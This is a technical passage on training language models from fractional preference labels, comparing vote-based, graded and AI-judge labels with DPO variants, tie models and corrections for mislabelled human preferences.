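Cho and colleagues derived their fractions from scores given to individual responses, rather than from choices between two responses. Their human data came from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which scores Reddit comments by upvotes minus downvotes, plus one. Under a post about cutting the sugar in recipes, the top comment scored 101 and three others scored 15, 14 and 9. The formula gives 0.91 for 101 against 9 and 0.52 for 15 against 14. Ordinary DPO would treat both results as certain, which is clearly less sensible. But nobody asked 110 readers to choose between the comments that scored 101 and 9, and a reader could vote for both or neither. For UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated responses from 1 to 10, Cho and colleagues raised 2 to the power of each rating and used the results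 as vote counts, so a lead of one point became odds of roughly 2 to 1.

They trained two models on the Reddit data and had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers from before and after preference training. On 805 general prompts, LLaMA 7B trained with DPO won only 33% of comparisons, so training made it considerably worse. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.3 won 52%, and DPO with vote-based labels won 55%. Most of the recovery therefore came from softening every label by the same amount, contrary to what Kim and colleagues found on UltraFeedback. With a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, plain DPO already won 56%. Constant smoothing reduced that to 50%, and vote-based labels gave 57%, within the margin of error of plain DPO. I would read the two sets of results together as evidence that constant smoothing helps a model that is badly overfitting and harms one that isn't, while labels that vary by pair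 are at least safe in both cases.

### Targets from grades

Grades such as "slightly better" don't come with numbers. Liu and colleagues tell raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population prefers the response. Their condition for such numbers to be valid labels is marginal unbiasedness, which requires that the average label across raters for any pair equal the share of the population that prefers A. Individual raters can be far off as long as their errors cancel.

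If the true share is 0.7, raters meet the condition when 80% of them say "slightly better" (0.75) and 20% say "the same" (0.5). They also meet it when 70% record a full win for A and 30% a full win for B. Liu and colleagues prove that every distribution of grades that satisfies the condition is a mixture of two-grade combinations like these.

They compare the condition to Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Everyone in that contest could see the ox, but a rater estimating how many people would prefer the short sky answer knows only her own reaction. If most raters assume that others share their taste, their errors don't cancel out.

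Raters who use the words in their ordinary sense also break the condition. If seven out of ten find A slightly better and three find B slightly better, the labels average 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6, below the true share of 0.7. If all ten find A slightly better, the labels average 0.75, but the true share is 1. The single-vote labels from VPO are also too low, averaging 0.567 when the true share is 0.7.

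When the condition holds, finer grades help. The cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so with unlimited data, hard labels and grades lead to the same model. With limited data, grades are less noisy. For a true share of 0.7, hard labels have a variance of 0.21, while the mixture of "slightly better" and "the same" has a variance of 0.01. Liu and colleagues analyze the benefit using Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a family of models can fit random noise. It limits how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data. They prove that finer grades never increase this complexity. It is highest for hard labels and lowest for exact probabilities, although the theorem doesn't give the size of the difference.

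The experiments used a large reward model to assign a probability to each pair, then drew hard, three-level and five-level labels from those probabilities, with "slightly better" set to 0.8. On RewardBench, a separate test of reward models, a reward model built on Llama 3.2 1B reached 76.7% accuracy with hard labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were under one percentage point. A program drew the labels to satisfy marginal unbiasedness, so the experiments confirm that the condition is useful but don't test whether human raters can meet it.

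Kim and colleagues convert quality ratings directly into labels, without polling a population. If A's rating exceeds B's by m points, the label is σ(γm), where γ is a scaling factor tuned on held-out data. With γ = 0.28, a lead of three points gives 0.7. Since the loss is lowest where σ(βh) equals the label, the probability cancels out and the target is βh = γm, a gap proportional to the difference in ratings. A label of 0.7 therefore means "three points better" in units that the developers chose, and it needn't match how often anyone would pick A.

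The method worked best on noisy data. On the Reddit dataset, Gemma 7B scored 6.84 on MT-bench before preference training, 6.49 after DPO and 7.23 with these labels. DPO achieved much of the same gain, scoring 7.08, when Kim and colleagues removed every pair whose scores differed by five or less. On UltraFeedback, removing close pairs lowered the score, which suggests that those pairs contain useful information when the ratings are reliable.

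### Targets from an AI judge

Developers can get a fraction for every pair from an AI judge with almost no extra computation, by reading off the probabilities it assigns to each verdict. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did this when they trained a harmless assistant using a language model's judgements instead of human ones. When the judge answered immediately, its probabilities worked much better as labels than hard labels did. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

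When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it usually chose one response clearly, and its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues then clamped the probabilities, replacing any outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. Clamping to 20–80% helped slightly and clamping to 40–60% helped more, so they used 40–60%.

A judge that assigns A a probability of 99% then produces a label of 0.6, which limits the target score gap to 0.41. That label doesn't estimate any probability, yet it trained a better model than the judge's own probability did. So a fraction can improve training just by keeping the gaps small, and a better result doesn't prove that the fraction was an accurate probability.

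### Good forecasts and good answers

A model that forecasts preferences well may still write worse answers. Hiroki Furuta and colleagues, in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, call this an objective mismatch. Suppose A and B are the only responses, and the reference model gives A a probability of 20%. At β = 1, a label of 0.7 multiplies A's odds by 7/3, which raises its probability to 37%. A chatbot that always gives its most likely answer would still give B, although 70% of people prefer A.

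Furuta and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 100 possible actions whose true reward rises steadily from one end to the other. They drew 500,000 training examples from a distribution with peaks near actions 20 and 70, and labelled pairs using the Bradley-Terry model. They fitted scores with each loss and computed the resulting policy. Conservative DPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its policy still had its highest peak in the low-reward region, where the data also peaked. Ordinary DPO and their own method put more probability on high-reward actions.

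The defence is that developers can already address this by adjusting β. The policy in the objection multiplies the data distribution by the exponential of the score, which amounts to setting β to 1. A smaller β would magnify the same accurate scores and move the policy towards high rewards. In the sky example, setting β to 0.1 raises A's probability from 20% to over 99.9%. Matching the label determines the reward gap, but a developer can still choose how strongly the policy acts on it.

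The good result for ordinary DPO is also weaker evidence for the method than it seems. If the hard labels had been random draws from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, DPO and conservative DPO would have had the same best fit, because training on separate votes is equivalent to training on their average. Their results differed, which suggests that the hard labels always recorded the more probable winner. DPO would then have exaggerated every gap between actions, which does no harm when the better action is always the one with the higher reward. If the labels reflected a divided public, the same exaggeration would mean ignoring the minority.

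### Geometric DPO uses the fraction as a weight

Furuta and colleagues propose geometric DPO, which replaces the probability of the winning response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(A)^p π(B)^(1−p), and swaps the weights for the loser. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

loss = −ln σ(β(2p − 1)h).

The factor 2p − 1 is 1 for a hard label, 0.4 for a label of 0.7 and 0 for a tie. The loss has no finite minimum for any label above 0.5. A label of 0.7 weakens the push on the gap, but the push never stops or reverses. The table compares the strength of the push as the gap grows, leaving out a common factor of β.

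| βh | DPO, hard label | Conservative DPO, 0.7 | Geometric DPO, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.002 | −0.30 | 0.03 |

Conservative DPO and geometric DPO start with the same gradient with respect to the gap, whatever the label. With a 70% label, conservative DPO's gradient shrinks to zero as the gap approaches 0.85, where geometric DPO's is still over 80% of its initial size.

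In geometric DPO, the factor of 0.4 also makes the push fade more slowly as the gap grows, so once βh passes about 2, a 0.7 pair gets a stronger push than a unanimous pair with the same gap. If two isolated pairs train side by side in small steps, the 0.7 pair's gap overtakes the unanimous pair's gap at about βh = 3. This may seldom matter in practice, because real pairs share parameters and training usually stops early, but geometric DPO is clearly using 0.7 to weight the pair rather than as a probability to reproduce. The geometric version of IPO does the same, weighting each pair by (2p − 1)² and keeping the target that a hard label would set.

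They tested these losses by training PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations, and step-by-step plans for everyday tasks (Plasma Plan). The labels came from the probabilities that a larger model, PaLM 2-L, gave to each verdict. Most labels on the existing pairs were above 0.95, so Furuta and colleagues created more evenly matched pairs by setting the originally preferred responses against new ones from PaLM 2-L. The table shows how often each trained model's responses beat PaLM 2-L's.

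| Dataset | Before preference training | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 16.2% | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful | 62.6% | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless | 62.8% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 47.7% | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

Geometric DPO beat ordinary DPO by two to three percentage points on every dataset. Conservative DPO, which trains the model to match the label, did worst where close calls were most common. It did much worse on Plasma Plan, especially against GPT-4's plans, where it won 36% of comparisons, compared with 66% for DPO and 72% for geometric DPO. When Furuta and colleagues removed the Plasma Plan pairs with labels of 0.8 or more, conservative DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L fell from 76% to 69%, while the other two methods improved slightly.

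This is what you'd expect if conservative DPO needed a smaller β. Labels near 0.7 set modest targets, so at a given β they move the policy less than hard labels do. Furuta and colleagues plot win rates against β for DPO and geometric DPO, and these peak at β = 0.1 and 0.3 respectively. A similar curve for conservative DPO at β below 0.1 would be more informative. Without it, we can't tell whether matching the fraction is at fault or the policy just stayed too close to its reference.

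Conservative DPO was the best of the three at predicting which plan the judge preferred. Ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on pairs like those in training to 62% on pairs involving GPT-4's plans and 66% on pairs involving GPT-3.5's. This is evidence for matching the fraction when training a reward model, which has to predict preferences on responses it hasn't seen. The mismatch appears when the same model both predicts preferences and generates responses, as in DPO.

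PaLM 2-L, rather than people, both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well each method trained the small model to produce answers that PaLM 2-L rates as better. A label of 0.7 may mean that PaLM 2-L rates A as only slightly better. In that case, always giving A is right, and a method that keeps raising A's probability will score well. Furuta and colleagues leave labels from human votes to future work, and a different method could win if people actually split seven to three.

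### Ties

The two methods differ most clearly at p = 0.5. Geometric DPO multiplies the gap by zero, so it ignores the pair. Conservative DPO pushes h back to zero whenever training on other pairs has moved it. Furuta and colleagues object that this forces the likelihoods of the two responses to balance, even though two equally good answers need no update. But h measures change from the reference model, so conservative DPO equalises the responses' implied rewards, not their likelihoods. If the reference makes the short sky answer a thousand times more likely than the long one, a label of 0.5 keeps it a thousand times more likely.

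Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that this restraint acts as regularization, and their experiments show why a model may need it. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. After DPO training on clear pairs alone, the reward gaps on new tied pairs averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of 13, because the model was almost certain, in one direction or the other, about translations that were equally good.

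Adding the tied pairs to DPO as ordinary wins for the marginally better translation kept the trained model closer to the reference model but lowered translation quality. Chen and colleagues instead gave ties their own probability, using two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model. The Rao-Kupper model (1967) assumes that a judge can't perceive differences below a threshold α. If A's reward exceeds B's by d, A wins with probability σ(d − α), B wins with probability σ(−d − α), and otherwise they tie. Davidson's model (1970) makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities.

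Both versions of DPO maintained translation quality with the tied pairs included and stayed closer to the reference model. With Rao-Kupper, the standard deviation of the gaps on new tied pairs fell from 13 to 1.3. The experiments didn't include conservative DPO with tied pairs labelled 0.5, so they don't show that a separate tie probability is better than a fractional label.

Liu and colleagues argue that modelling ties separately isn't worth the added complexity. The Rao-Kupper model needs an extra parameter, and five grades would need more, while a reward model only has to rank responses, not predict ties. They tested coding ties as 0.5 and varied the share of ties in a fixed number of training pairs. With ties making up a quarter of the data, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for the Gemma model and barely changed for the Llama model. The cross-entropy loss against the labelling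 model's probabilities improved much more, falling from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma and from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama, so the ties mainly reduced overconfidence. Models trained only on ties learned nothing about which response was better.

Counting a tie as half a vote changes the reward gap that the fraction implies. Six votes for A, two for B and two ties give a label of 0.7 and a reward gap of 0.85. Davidson's model bases the gap on the ratio of outright wins, so six wins to two give ln 3, or 1.10. The half-vote rule treats the two ties as evidence that the answers are closer in quality, while Davidson's model attributes them to raters' general tendency to declare a tie when answers are close.

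## The view that a fraction is error to be corrected

If all ten raters of the sky pair prefer the short answer, A, but three vote for B by mistake, a model that learns to predict 0.7 has learned the mistakes along with the preference. On this view, developers should work out what the raters would have recorded without mistakes and train on that. Epidemiologists similarly correct for a test's known error rate when they estimate how common a disease is.

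The case for this view is strongest when one response is clearly better. If B said that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, three votes in ten for B would mostly show that some raters misunderstand the physics, and nobody would want a chatbot to give this explanation to three users in ten. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes labelling as two stages. A rater first forms a preference, which may follow the Bradley-Terry model, and then something outside the rater's judgement, such as a distraction or deliberate tampering, may reverse the recorded label.

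### Agreement rates and error rates

The usual evidence for a high error rate is that raters often disagree. In *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts to compare the preferences of human annotators and two language models with each other and with the dataset's own labels. The people judged 200 pairs and the models 1,000. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%, which the researchers interpreted as roughly 25% to 45% noise. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cite similar agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers.

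The rate at which two judges disagree overstates the error rate of each, because they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If both err independently with probability ε, they agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Agreement of 76% then implies an error rate of about 14%, and agreement of 57% implies about 31%. So even if every disagreement were a mistake, the error rates would be well below 25% to 45%.

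Careful raters disagree too. If 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time without anyone making a mistake, which is near the bottom of the range Liang and colleagues found. They attribute the noise to "inherent differences" between annotators' preferences, which sounds more like taste than error. We can use an agreement rate to calculate an upper limit on independent random error, but not to determine how much of the disagreement is error.

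There is better evidence that errors do damage when they occur. Liang and colleagues deliberately reversed some of the labels in two datasets, and reversing only 10% lowered DPO's win rate considerably.

### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that each recorded preference is the reverse of the true one with probability ε, which is below one half and the same for every pair. They wanted a loss whose average over the possible flips equals the DPO loss on the correct label.

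Write L(A) for the DPO loss when A wins, −ln σ(βh), and L(B) for the loss when B wins, −ln σ(−βh). If the record shows a win for A, the robust loss is

[(1 − ε) L(A) − ε L(B)] / (1 − 2ε),

and if it shows a win for B, L(A) and L(B) change places. Now suppose A is the true winner, so that the record shows A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. On average, L(A) has the coefficient [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which is 1. The coefficient of L(B) is [−ε(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)] / (1 − 2ε), which is 0. Only the clean DPO loss remains.

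Conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, has a plus sign where this formula has a minus, so the two methods move the label in opposite directions. At ε = 0.3, a vote for A contributes 1.75 L(A) − 0.75 L(B). Each vote counts for more than it would without the correction, and the flipped votes cancel the excess.

That cancellation requires many votes. Because L(B) − L(A) = βh, the robust loss for a single vote for A is L(A) − 0.75βh. Plain DPO's push on the gap fades as the model's prediction approaches the label, but the extra term adds a constant push of 0.75β. If each pair has one vote and the model can memorise the pairs separately, nothing cancels this constant push and the loss falls without limit. The method therefore relies even more than DPO does on the model treating similar pairs alike.

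The correction also magnifies sampling error. If a share s of the records favour A, the implied clean share is

p = (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.3, an error of two percentage points in s becomes an error of five points in p. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a matching result for a simplified class of policies, whose log-probabilities depend linearly on a fixed set of features. If the reference policy covers those features well, their bound on the shortfall in reward grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). The number of comparisons needed grows by the square of that factor, which is 6.25 at ε = 0.3 and 25 at ε = 0.4.

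### Three targets from the same ten votes

Seven votes for A and three for B, with ε set to 0.3, give an average robust loss of

0.7 [1.75 L(A) − 0.75 L(B)] + 0.3 [1.75 L(B) − 0.75 L(A)] = L(A).

This equals the plain DPO loss for a pair on which everyone chose A. A loss that matches the fraction would stop raising the model's probability that A is better at 0.7. Label smoothing with ε = 0.3 turns each vote for A into a label of 0.7 and each vote for B into a label of 0.3, so with 70% of votes for A, the average label is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

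| Treatment of the ten votes | Probability of A that the model learns | DPO target h, β = 0.1 | IPO target h, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for flips, ε = 0.3 | 1 | infinite | 5 |
| Match the fraction | 0.7 | 8.47 | 2 |
| Smooth every vote, ε = 0.3 | 0.58 | 3.23 | 0.8 |

The votes are the same in every row, so a developer can't use them to work out which row is right. If the three votes for B were slips, the target should be 1. If they came from people who like long answers, or from a rater who wavers, 0.7 is the correct forecast. Smoothing makes sense when the developer knows only that A was recorded as the winner and suspects the record might be wrong. Separate votes already contain whatever errors the raters made, so smoothing them adds the errors a second time. A target of 0.58 would be an accurate forecast only for new raters who split seven to three and then misclicked 30% of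 the time. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2026) also analyses mislabelling and uncertainty as separate kinds of noise.

The answer is also very sensitive to the flip rate ε. With the same ten votes, an ε of 0.1 gives a clean share of 0.75 and a target of 1.10 for βh, while 0.2 gives 0.83 and 1.61. At 0.3 the target is infinite. Above 0.3 the formula gives an impossible share greater than 1, and the average robust loss on the pair has no minimum. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that ε is known, and in practice tune it on held-out data.

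ROPO, a method from Liang and colleagues, does not need ε. It multiplies DPO's gradient on each pair by the probability that the model already gives to the recorded winner. A label to which the model gives very low probability then has almost no effect, whereas in DPO it would have the largest effect. The resulting loss is σ(−βh), the probability the model gives to the recorded loser. Liang and colleagues prove that flipping labels at any rate below one half does not change the solution that minimizes this loss.

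On the sky pair, seven votes for A and three for B produce a net push toward A proportional to 0.4 σ(βh) σ(−βh), which shrinks as the gap grows but never reverses. The same happens with any majority for A, so a 51–49 vote has the same infinite target as a unanimous one. ROPO doesn't need the flip rate because, on a single pair, it amounts to majority rule. The researchers recommend mixing it with ordinary DPO, which makes the target finite again. With equal weights on the two losses, a 70–30 split gives A a probability of 0.77.

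### Tests with known flip rates

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on a task where they knew the correct labels. GPT-2 large, a small language model, continued the openings of IMDb film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive each review was. They kept 12,000 pairs with clearly different scores, trained on 10,000 of them and reversed 40% of the labels at random. The table shows the average score, out of 1, after 1,000 training steps.

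| Method | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | clean | 0.99 |
| DPO | 40% reversed | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO | 40% reversed | 0.83 |
| IPO | 40% reversed | 0.82 |
| Robust DPO | 40% reversed | 0.99 |

They also applied the correction to a reward model and then trained the policy by reinforcement learning. The score was 0.78 with plain labels, 0.87 with smoothed labels and 0.94 with the robust loss. So smoothing helped when training used a separate reward model, although it hurt in DPO.

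The DPO results are in the order that the targets predict. With 40% of the labels reversed, plain DPO has a target probability of 0.6, or βh = 0.41. Smoothing at ε = 0.4 lowers this to 0.52, or βh = 0.08, which hardly moves the policy. But random flips below one half don't change which response wins on average. They only shrink the gap, and a smaller β would enlarge it again. For IPO, correcting for a flip rate ε is equivalent to reducing τ, because it gives the same loss, up to a constant, as multiplying τ by 1 − 2ε. Robust IPO on this dataset is therefore the same as plain IPO with a fifth of the τ. The experiment shows that the correction works when its assumptions hold, but some of the advantage may come from tuning.

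Nobody knows the true flip rate in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best results at 0.1, far below the rates people infer from disagreement. With GPT-2 large, DPO improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 22.2%, conservative DPO by 18.3% and robust DPO by 24.3%. With Llama 2 7B, the figures were 45.8%, 39.2% and 51.2%. These gains are much smaller than on IMDb, as you'd expect if random flips are a small part of the data.

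A more recent test was less favourable. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and gave robust DPO the exact rate at which they had flipped the labels. They measured win rates against a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. DPO's win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped, and robust DPO raised these to 49.4% and 40.0%. With 30% flipped, even the correct value of ε recovered only about a third of the loss, and conservative DPO did worse than no correction, at 29.9%.

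### Looking for the wrong labels

A single flip rate applies the correction to every pair, including those that raters could hardly get wrong. Wang and colleagues tried to identify individual bad labels. They trained ten reward models on the same Helpful and Harmless data, shuffled differently for each, and averaged the score gap between the two responses in each pair. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the response the rater had rejected scored higher on average, even though the models had trained on that label.

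They checked the method by having GPT-4 label the validation pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of the pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps. In one pair with a gap near zero, the user wanted help with a running routine. The preferred response asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the rejected one asked what kind of program they were looking for. It is hard to call either choice an error.

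Reward models trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing on the validation set. Reversing those labels made the labels useful. Wang and colleagues then compared flipping the suspect labels with softening them, in some cases adding a margin that required bigger score gaps on clearer pairs. Policies trained on the resulting reward models improved more on harmful prompts than on requests for help. Training also stayed stable without a KL penalty, whereas the policy drifted rapidly with the uncorrected reward models.

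The uncorrected reward models predicted the original validation labels more accurately than the corrected ones did, which counts against calling the suspect labels random errors. Random errors in a validation set are unpredictable, so they lower every model's accuracy without changing which model is most accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting to noise, but if the uncorrected models predicted these labels better on new pairs, some of the supposed noise must follow a pattern. That pattern might be a shared bias, such as one toward confident answers, or a preference that the crowd workers held and GPT-4 didn't.

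Xu and colleagues build such patterns into the flip model. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how probable the language model finds them, and the rewards implied by the policy. The loss is

−ln[(1 − ε) σ(βh) + ε σ(−βh)],

with ε now varying from pair to pair. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time is the same formula with ε fixed at 0.05. For a 70–30 split and ε = 0.3, the target is again infinite, but a vote that the model contradicts can cost at most 1.2, so no single record dominates. A pair with ε = 0.5 has no effect, and above 0.5 the push reverses. If the model put the flip probability for the sky pair at 0.6, because the answers differ so much in length, seven votes for A would become evidence for B.

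The test of FA-DPO used flips generated by a model of the same general form as its own, reversing a label whenever the flip probability exceeded 0.8. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels reversed, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with FA-DPO picked the better response 70.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% for ROPO, the best competitor, and 47.7% for robust DPO, which is below chance. Uniform correction fails when errors cluster in certain kinds of pairs. With no added flips, however, FA-DPO's win rate was 66.9% and plain DPO's was 67.0%, so most of the advantage depended on errors of the kind FA-DPO was designed to find.

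Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, look for unreliable raters instead of unreliable pairs. They give each rater a reliability η, the probability that a label from that rater is correct, and combine it with the model's own prediction. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability q, the label is correct with probability

w = qη / [qη + (1 − q)(1 − η)].

The method trains on w as a fractional label, then resets each rater's reliability to the average w of that rater's labels, and repeats.

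Suppose all ten raters of the sky pair have a reliability of 0.7. At the start, the model gives A a 0.5 probability of being better, so each vote has w = 0.7 and the labels average 0.58 for A, as in smoothing. Once the model has learned 0.58, the same votes average 0.65, and the target rises towards 1 with further rounds. RE-PO's target therefore moves from the bottom row of the table of targets to the top as the model becomes more confident. If the reliability stayed at 0.9, the value Cao and colleagues start from, the target would rise only to 0.75.

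The method raised a DPO-trained Mistral 7B model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% with a starting reliability of 0.9. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the win rate was about 31%. The training data for these runs didn't identify raters, so all the labels shared one reliability. With MultiPref, which has labels from 227 identified people, the gain was 3 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama 3 8B.

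These methods still assume that one response is better. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also allows for ties, where a pair has no useful direction. At each step it compares the pair's current gap with the average gap in training. A gap well above average is evidence that the label is correct, one well below average that it is flipped, and one near average that the pair is a tie. The method gives these three possibilities weights that add up to 1. The loss then mixes ordinary DPO, DPO with the responses swapped, and a term that pulls the gap towards zero.

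Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average, and the next-best method won 55.5%. With 30% of the training pairs replaced by exact ties, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 68.5%, and RE-PO's was 51.6%. On MultiPref, the average tie weight was 0.081 for pairs where raters were unanimous, 0.090 where they were divided and 0.100 where most called the pair a tie. The order is right, but the differences are so small that the method handles a divided pair almost like a unanimous one.

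It isn't clear that PLC-DPO works by finding flips. In a test with 20% of labels reversed, Cho, Ahn and Yun report an average flip weight of 0.47 on reversed pairs and 0.20 on the others. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model and examined it at the end of training. PLC-DPO did very well, with a win rate near 54% at every flip rate, but reversed pairs received no more of the correction than they would by chance. The method also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so its benefit may come largely from limiting the gaps, as other fractional labels do.

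Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can detect. Suppose someone knows the true score gap d between two responses and must decide from a single vote whether the record was flipped, with even odds beforehand. They will be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 1% for a pair that people truly prefer 99 to 1 and 30% for one they prefer 70 to 30. Wrong labels are therefore much harder to find on close pairs than on lopsided ones. Their own method, which leaves a label alone unless the model clearly contradicts it, flagged about 30% of the flipped labels in the Qwen experiment, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones.

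### Consistent minorities and checkable answers

Three people who like to read about sunsets produce the same votes as three people who misclick. In both cases, robust DPO with ε = 0.3 trains the policy as if the three had wanted the short answer. When their preference is real, the correction removes it from the data.

Estimating each rater's reliability can make this worse. Suppose one of the three raters labels hundreds of pairs and consistently prefers the fuller answer. As the model learns the majority's taste, RE-PO lowers its estimate of her reliability, perhaps to 0.2. On a new pair where the model favors neither answer, her vote for the fuller one then becomes a label of 0.8 for the shorter one. If she had been careless, her estimated reliability would have ended up near 0.5, and her votes would carry no information instead of counting against her choices. Cao and colleagues prove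 that the method recovers true reliabilities if the model already matches the true preferences, but a model that has learned the majority's taste doesn't meet that condition when tastes differ. They report a sizeable group of down-weighted raters in MultiPref. Better scores on AlpacaEval 2 can't establish that those raters were careless, because an automatic judge that shares the majority's taste would also give higher scores to a model trained to ignore them.

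Defenders of correction can reply that many questions have a right answer. If B says the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, a rater who chooses B for that explanation is mistaken, however sincere and consistent she is. The same goes for a wrong sum or a program that doesn't run. A training method that kept every consistent minority preference would preserve common misconceptions, so for these questions a target of 1 for A is better than 0.7.

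I find this reply convincing for such questions, but it supports checking answers more than it supports the flip model. Robust DPO needs errors to be less common than correct answers, and misconceptions are often popular. If seven raters in ten believed the sea explanation, the correction would turn their 70% into certainty and make the model worse than if it had matched the votes. Where developers can check the answer, they can set the label directly. They can also mix checked pairs into each rater's work and count the errors, which gives an estimate of ε that doesn't rely on disagreement. That estimate would apply reasonably well to misclicks on questions of taste, since people misclick about as easily on those as on factual questions. It wouldn't apply to errors of knowledge, and it would give no reason to count the sunset readers as mistaken.

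## The view that a grade measures how much better a response is

Suppose all ten raters prefer the short sky answer, A, to the long one, B. All ten also prefer A to a third answer, C, which says the sky is blue because it reflects the sea. Both pairs have a vote share of 1, but A is only a little better than B, while C would mislead the reader. Hiring more raters wouldn't reveal this difference, because nobody disagrees about either pair. A rater can record the difference with one extra click, by calling A "slightly better" than B and "much better" than C.

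On this view, a grade measures the size of an improvement, and large improvements should affect training more than small ones. Grading adds little time, since a rater spends most of her time reading the two responses. RLHF also needs this information, because the policy maximises its average score, which depends on the size of each score gap as well as its sign. If C scores no lower than B, the policy gains at least as much from shortening a correct explanation as from dropping a false one.

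On this view, if "slightly better" is recorded as 0.7, the number represents how strongly A is preferred. It isn't a prediction that three in ten raters would choose B, or a sign that the label might be wrong.

### Rating scales and what becomes of the grades

In 2022, Anthropic's crowd workers used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one response to another. Meta's raters chose among four grades for *Llama 2* (2023): "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". Nvidia first asked its raters to judge each response separately, on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) then added direct comparisons, scored from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero because the researchers wanted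 raters to look for small differences instead of choosing a neutral score.

Nvidia's guidelines define the three strengths by the kind of fault involved. "Slightly better" covers minor differences and matters of personal taste, and applies only when the responses are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. "Better" means one response is clearly superior but the other is still appropriate. "Much better" applies when, for example, one answer is correct and the other isn't. Under these rules, the two correct sky answers would probably differ by one grade. Raters who find two responses tied in every other way must choose the shorter, which here is A. But in the guidelines' example about photosynthesis, the longer answer is slightly better because of its formatting and extra facts.

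Most grades are never used in the training loss. Anthropic's public dataset has more than 160,000 pairs and records only which response the rater preferred. The Llama 3 team used its four grades mainly to decide which pairs to keep.

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia kept the grades but combined them in a way that removed most disagreement. Three to five raters judged each pair. The team took the three most similar grades, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped pairs whose three most similar grades were still more than two points apart, and pairs whose average rounded to zero.

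When raters disagree, this procedure can drop a pair with a lopsided vote and keep one with a closer vote. Suppose three raters split two to one, and each calls their favourite "slightly better". The average is 0.33, which rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped. If five raters split three to two, the three most similar grades all come from the majority, and the pair enters training as "slightly better".

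### Margins and weights

Developers can put a grade into the loss in two ways. Write m for the grade, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", and d for the score gap between winner and loser. The ordinary loss on a hard label is −ln σ(d). Llama 2's reward model used a margin, which subtracts an amount from the gap before computing the loss:

margin loss = −ln σ(d − m).

The model then has to reach a gap of m to get the loss that it would otherwise have had at zero. Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the grade instead:

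weighted loss = −m ln σ(d).

A "much better" then counts as three wins, exactly as if the pair appeared three times in the data.

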